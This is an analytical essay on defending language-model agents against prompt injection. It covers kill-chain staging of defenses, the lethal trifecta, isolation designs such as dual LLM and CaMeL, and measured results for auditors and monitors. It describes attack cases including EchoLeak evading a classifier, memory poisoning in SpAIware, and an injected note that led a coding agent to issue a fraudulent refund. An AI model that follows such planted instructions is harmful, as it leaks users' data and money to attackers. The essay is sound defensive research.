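Brodt and colleagues sort 21 classes of defense by the attack stage they interrupt. Each class prevents an attack, makes it less likely to succeed or limits the damage afterwards. They also rate how much each class interferes with normal use and how much work it takes to install and maintain. They ran no experiments, so the ratings are their judgements. The table gives one example for each stage.

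| Stage | Example | Effect on normal use | Work to install | Work to maintain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Sanitizer for incoming text | Low | Low | High |
| Privilege escalation | Agreement among several agents | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Reconnaissance | None listed | | | |
| Persistence | User confirmation before saving a memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Command and control | Sanitizer for fetched text | Low | Low | High |
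| Lateral movement | Tools limited to the current step | Medium | High | Medium |
| Actions on objective | Sandbox | High | High | Low |

A sanitizer inspects untrusted text before the model reads it, using fixed rules, a classifier or another language model. It doesn't burden users when it works, but somebody has to update it as attackers find new wording. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier by never mentioning AI. A sanitizer can also inspect pages the assistant fetches later, which helps defend against command and control. In ZombAI, it would have had to recognise the instructions in each new GitHub issue.

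Requiring several agents to agree before the application acts makes a jailbreak harder, because the attack has to work on all of them. The extra agents add delay, and they provide less protection if the same wording works on every agent, which is likely when they run on the same model.

With user confirmation, the assistant asks its owner before saving anything to memory. In SpAIware, the victim would have seen a request to store an instruction they had never given. However, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warns that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions. Another defense is to wipe the application's stored state regularly. This shortens an infection without anyone having to notice it, but it also erases useful facts, such as that Maria is the accountant.

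To limit lateral movement, the application can give the model only the tools it needs for the current step. While reading new messages, the email assistant would have its search tool but no tool for sending email. The developer has to redesign the agent to work this way and write new rules whenever it gets a new tool. This defense does little against a worm like Morris II, which spreads when the assistant writes emails its user requested.

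A sandbox runs the agent's actions in an isolated environment with strict limits on what can enter or leave. It could have contained the remote-control program that Devin downloaded. It would not protect the invoices if the owner wants the assistant to send mail, because the mail has to leave the sandbox. Canary tokens, another defense at the same stage, are unique markers hidden in sensitive data that set off an alarm when read or sent. They are much easier to install than a sandbox and have little effect on users, but they reveal a theft only after the attacker's instructions have reached the data.

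Brodt and colleagues conclude that strong prevention reduces usability. This is plausible, but it follows partly from their definitions. They rate a defense's effect on normal use as high when it places hard limits on what the application can do, and the same limits make prevention reliable. Only two of the 21 classes of defense, sandboxes and designs that process instructions and data separately, are purely preventive, and both have the worst usability rating. A third, programmable rules for what the agent may do, can be preventive if the rules are strict, and its effect on usability depends on the rules.

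They also find that research has concentrated on the first two stages, initial access and privilege escalation. They count three classes of defense for lateral movement, three for command and control and seven for actions on objective. The seven are weak evidence of neglect, since the paper discusses only five for privilege escalation. The imbalance is clearer in the works they cite. Their table cites 19 works on privilege escalation and four on initial access, although several of the 19 have "prompt injection" in their titles and could as easily be listed under initial access.

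Reconnaissance has no listed defense, even though their essay advises developers to constrain it. This gap is less serious than it looks because only one of the 36 catalogued attacks includes reconnaissance, and giving the model fewer tools at each step would also limit what an injected prompt could be used to discover.

### Barriers that an attack can skip

The case for defending every stage is that imperfect barriers add up. Suppose a developer places barriers at initial access, privilege escalation, persistence, lateral movement and actions on objective. Each stops half of the attempts that reach it. If an attack has to pass all five and they fail independently, its chance of success is

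$$0.5^5 = \frac{1}{32} \approx 3\%$$

The stranger's email about the invoices needs no jailbreak, no memory and no second system. It skips the middle three barriers, so its chance is

$$0.5^2 = 25\%$$

Improving the barriers that an attack skips doesn't lower its success rate. Even if all three of those barriers were perfect, a quarter of such emails would still succeed. If the developer instead improved the last barrier to stop 90% of attempts, the success rate would fall to 5%.

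The independence of the barriers matters as much as their number. If the same half of all attempts gets past every barrier, 50% succeed and the four extra barriers add nothing. The success rate against real systems falls somewhere between 3% and 50%. It is probably closer to 50% when the sanitizer, the agent and the agents that check its work are all language models, since wording that misleads one may mislead the others. A firewall that blocks unknown servers fails for different reasons, so adding one to a language model gives more protection than adding a second model.

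Every attack needs a way in and a final action, but attackers can skip some other stages. The incident catalogue gives an idea of how often they could do so, although it consists mostly of researchers' demonstrations. A perfect defense against persistence would affect 17 of the 36 attacks. Perfect defenses against reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, and lateral movement would together affect 22.

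Even 17 overstates the number of attacks that would be stopped, because several of the 17, including EchoLeak, could do their damage the first time the application read the attacker's text.

Brodt and colleagues mark 33 of the 36 attacks for privilege escalation, which makes a perfect defense against jailbreaks look much better. But they label 12 of those marks "control bypass", and training a model to refuse more requests would not necessarily fix a control outside the model.

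Defenses in the middle of the chain can still limit damage. If the stranger's email also gets the assistant to remember the instruction, blocking the save doesn't make the first theft less likely, but it could prevent later ones. Developers who want fewer successful attacks should therefore start by defending the final action, and also protect the memory if they are worried about long, unnoticed attacks.

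Restricting actions can also defend against some of the middle stages. The application saves memories, fetches new pages and sends emails at the model's request. A single check on these requests could interrupt persistence, command and control, lateral movement and the final theft, without the developer having to determine which stage the attack had reached.

### Removing one of three conditions

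Willison's lethal trifecta applies this idea to data theft. As Brodt and colleagues summarize it, an attacker can steal data through a language-model application if the application reads untrusted input, has access to sensitive data and can communicate with the outside. These conditions can arise in any order, but all three are necessary, so removing any one of them prevents the theft.

The email assistant meets all three, because strangers can write to it, the mailbox is private and it can send messages. Its developer could have it read only mail from known contacts, block its access to old correspondence, or have it write drafts for the owner to send. Each option removes something people want from an email assistant, but the last probably removes the least, as long as the owner reads the drafts.

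The third condition is easy to underestimate because in EchoLeak, a browser only had to load an image to meet it. A list of approved sites may not prevent data leaks. In the ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, an approved domain had expired, so an attacker could buy it for $5 and receive customer records there.

Data theft was an outcome of 20 of the 36 catalogued attacks. Reliably removing one condition of the trifecta would stop the theft in all 20, a better result than even a perfect defense against persistence could achieve. The other 16 include attacks that ran code, transferred cryptocurrency or controlled household devices. The trifecta does not cover these, because an attacker can open the windows in someone's home without reading private data or receiving anything back.

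For data theft, the trifecta is consistent with the advice to assume that entry will succeed, and it is simpler to apply. A developer whose application lacks one of the three conditions can rule out data theft without working out how an attack might persist or spread. The stages become useful again when the conditions change over time. For example, an assistant might read an untrusted page on Monday, save an instruction from it, and gain access to private files on Friday. A developer who checked each session separately might never see all three conditions at once.

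### Separating instructions from untrusted data

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the broader rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action. The rule also requires that the agent's output not leak data through links or influence what the agent does later. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can meet this standard, so they describe six designs for agents with narrower jobs.

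| Design | How it limits untrusted text | What an injection may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Cause a different choice from the list, if it is in the user's request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Change the content that those calls send |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for its own document |
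| Dual LLM | One model reads the text without tools, and another uses tools without seeing the text | Falsify the values that the first model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program before any untrusted text arrives | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The application removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the removal |

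In one of their examples, which resembles the invoice email, a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounting department. If the agent has a simple design, instructions in one malicious file could make it collect other documents and send them to the attacker. In the map-reduce design, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file could still be mistaken for an invoice and included, but the attacker could also get a file included by sending a real invoice.

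The dual LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023, allows more complicated work. A privileged model plans the task and calls the tools. To get something from an untrusted document, such as an email address, it uses a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's output goes into a variable that the privileged model can refer to by name but never reads. Ordinary software inserts the value when a tool runs. This closes the route used in the calendar attack on Gemini, where the calendar agent passed event titles as text to the model that controlled the other agents. An injection could still make the quarantined model extract the attacker's address instead of the right one.

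CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, takes the separation further. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite it as the example of a code-then-execute design. If a user asked such a system to email today's schedule to their boss, its program would read the calendar, ask a model to format the entries and send the result. Text in the calendar can alter the message but cannot change the recipient, because the program already contains the address. CaMeL also labels data with restrictions on where it may go, so the system can refuse a tool call that would send private data to the wrong person.

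These designs make much of the staged analysis unnecessary for the applications they suit. A customer service bot that can only provide an order link or open a settings page gives an attack nowhere to persist or spread, so its developer only needs to check the list of actions.

However, the stages can reveal a gap in a design that looks complete, because they lead a developer to ask how an injection might survive from one step to the next. Brodt and colleagues point out that delayed tool invocation, the technique in the Gemini attack, gets around plan-then-execute because the model makes its next plan with the attacker's text still in its context. A developer therefore also has to keep untrusted text out of the context whenever the model makes a later plan.

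### What the defenses achieve and what they cost

The design patterns come with reasoning and case studies but no measured rates. Wang and colleagues describe CaMeL without testing it, but they tested four defenses that restrict or check an agent's actions. The running costs of these four defenses appear below as percentages of an undefended agent's.

| Defense | What it does | Time | Input tokens |
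|---|---|---|---|
| Tool filter | Disables tools that the task does not need | 84% | 77% |
| Task Shield | Checks each action against the user's task | 311% | 178% |
| Melon | Runs the agent again with the user's request hidden, to expose actions that come from injected text | 192% | 213% |
| Progent | Applies access rules to tool calls | 79% | 104% |

Melon and Progent almost eliminated attacks that tried to switch the agent to a different tool. Neither helped much when the attack kept the same tool but changed an account number, distorted a calculation or gave the agent a false fact to base a decision on. The action still looked permitted, and neither defense checked the reasoning behind it. Progent saved time only by refusing early, and even without an attack, its task-completion score fell below 0.3 out of 1. These results all come from GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, so the exact rates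 may not apply to current agents.

This loss of function is common among defenses. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 published defenses and judged that 34 could not support tasks in which the agent must choose its actions based on what it reads.

A more recent test used current agents and attacks made for such tasks. In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) planted text in the working environments of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They kept 479 attacks that had succeeded through at least two connected steps while the agent continued its normal work. In one, an agent checking refunds against a shop's records issued a legitimate refund, and the response included a false note that an earlier refund on another order had never reached the customer. The agent compared the order, amount and payee with genuine records, believed the note and paid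 another $3,612.59.

This attack used the right tool for its usual purpose. A fixed plan could not have listed the refunds in advance, because the request left the agent to work out from the records which ones were due. The simplest alternative is to block any action that untrusted text has influenced, but in this study that would have stopped between 84% and 100% of legitimate actions, because these agents constantly read files, tool results and stored notes that an attacker might be able to alter. The strictest version of separation may therefore suit a narrow customer service bot, but it would leave a coding agent almost unable to work.

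Liu and colleagues built an auditor that examines each action just before it takes effect. It divides the action into parts, such as the recipient and the amount, and traces where each value came from and what led the agent to use it. Copying an amount from an untrusted record is acceptable if the task calls for it, but using the same record as a reason to issue an extra refund may not be. The auditor blocks an action if an untrusted source changed it in an important way that the user's request doesn't support, and that source also either steered the decision without authority or contradicted other evidence.

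With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the auditor caught 86% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocked 6% to 8% of the others. The table compares it with two earlier auditors, VIGIL and ARGUS, using the same model and only the tool calls that all three can judge. VIGIL checks an action against the user's intent, and ARGUS also requires support from a trusted source.

| Auditor | Harmful calls blocked, Claude Code | Other calls blocked, Claude Code | Harmful calls blocked, Codex | Other calls blocked, Codex |
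|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' auditor | 86.9% | 7.0% | 87.5% | 7.1% |
| ARGUS | 75.4% | 48.1% | 77.8% | 20.0% |
| VIGIL | 29.7% | 20.9% | 50.4% | 28.5% |

The new auditor is clearly better here, but users would still notice its errors. In runs with no attack, it withheld a finished result 8% to 14% of the time. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, that rose to 21% to 38%. It also did worse on code review, where it missed 22% to 67% of the harmful actions, depending on the models.

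The experiment was easier for the defender than a real attack might be. Liu and colleagues replayed recorded runs, and the attackers had written their text in advance without trying to deceive the auditor. The auditor reads that text too, so the kind of adaptive attack that has defeated other defenses could also fool it. It may then fail when the agent does, as in the 50% case above.

These results support the advice from staged models for agents that have to act on what they read. No single barrier is good enough, so it makes sense to combine an auditor with limits on tools and an outside control such as a firewall. But the auditor applies the same test to persistence, lateral movement and theft, so it doesn't need to identify which stage an action belongs to.

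### Detecting an attack from the order of its steps

A defender could also use the stages to recognise an attack in progress. Reading a password file or contacting a website may be innocent on its own, but doing one straight after the other is suspicious. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, July 2026) uses a six-stage kill chain and proposes a detector based on this idea. The detector would sit between an agent and the tools it reaches through the Model Context Protocol, and would watch the whole session, whereas existing defenses judge each call alone.

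1. Reconnaissance: the attacker finds out which tools are available.
2. Trust building: ordinary, harmless calls establish a normal pattern.
3. Injection: instructions appear in a tool's description or output.
4. Escalation: calls move from reading to writing, or involve more sensitive data.
5. Lateral movement: the activity spreads to other servers or agents.
6. Exfiltration: a call sends data out.

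ChainWatch would convert each call into 20 numbers describing features such as the type of action, the sensitivity of its inputs and the time since the previous call. A hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring a sequence of unseen states from visible events, would then estimate the stage. It combines how well each event fits a state with how likely one state is to follow another. Five rules would also check the latest ten calls for suspicious patterns. One would block a call that sends out sensitive data within five calls of reading it, and another would block a change to a configuration file at a late stage. The other three would only warn a person, for example about a sudden jump of two or more stages.

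Narayan and colleagues have not built the system. They have no dataset, ran no other detector for comparison and report no detection or false-alarm rates. They traced five attacks from earlier research through the design on paper and assigned the stages and feature values themselves. For one of the five, an attack that redirects WhatsApp messages, they record a critical alert, but the only rule that fires is the one for a sudden jump, which should produce a warning.

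The scenarios also include no harmless sessions, where a detector of this kind is most likely to fail. In the fraud example, an agent checks a bank balance, lists the payees, adds a new one and transfers money. Somebody paying a new plumber would produce the same four calls in the same order, and ChainWatch would block the payment if it assigned them the same stages. Its statistical model has no state for ordinary work, apart from the trust-building stage, so it classifies every session as some part of an attack. The team expects false alarms from another rule, which flags sensitive data moving between several servers, because normal office tasks also move such data.

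Older research gives some reason to pursue the idea. Narayan and colleagues cite work in which hidden Markov models predicted the next stage of a network intrusion from a series of security alerts. But those models started from activity already flagged as suspicious, while ChainWatch would start from every call an agent makes.

The auditor that Liu and colleagues tested also reads the session's history, but uses it to trace where the payee and the decision to pay came from. This could distinguish paying the plumber from paying the thief even though the calls are identical, because the user asked for one payment and an untrusted document prompted the other. However, the study compared complete auditors, so it does not show how much of the measured improvement came from seeing earlier events, and it did not test whether their order matters. A direct test would give the same auditor the pending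 action alone, then with the earlier events in random order, and then with them in their true order.
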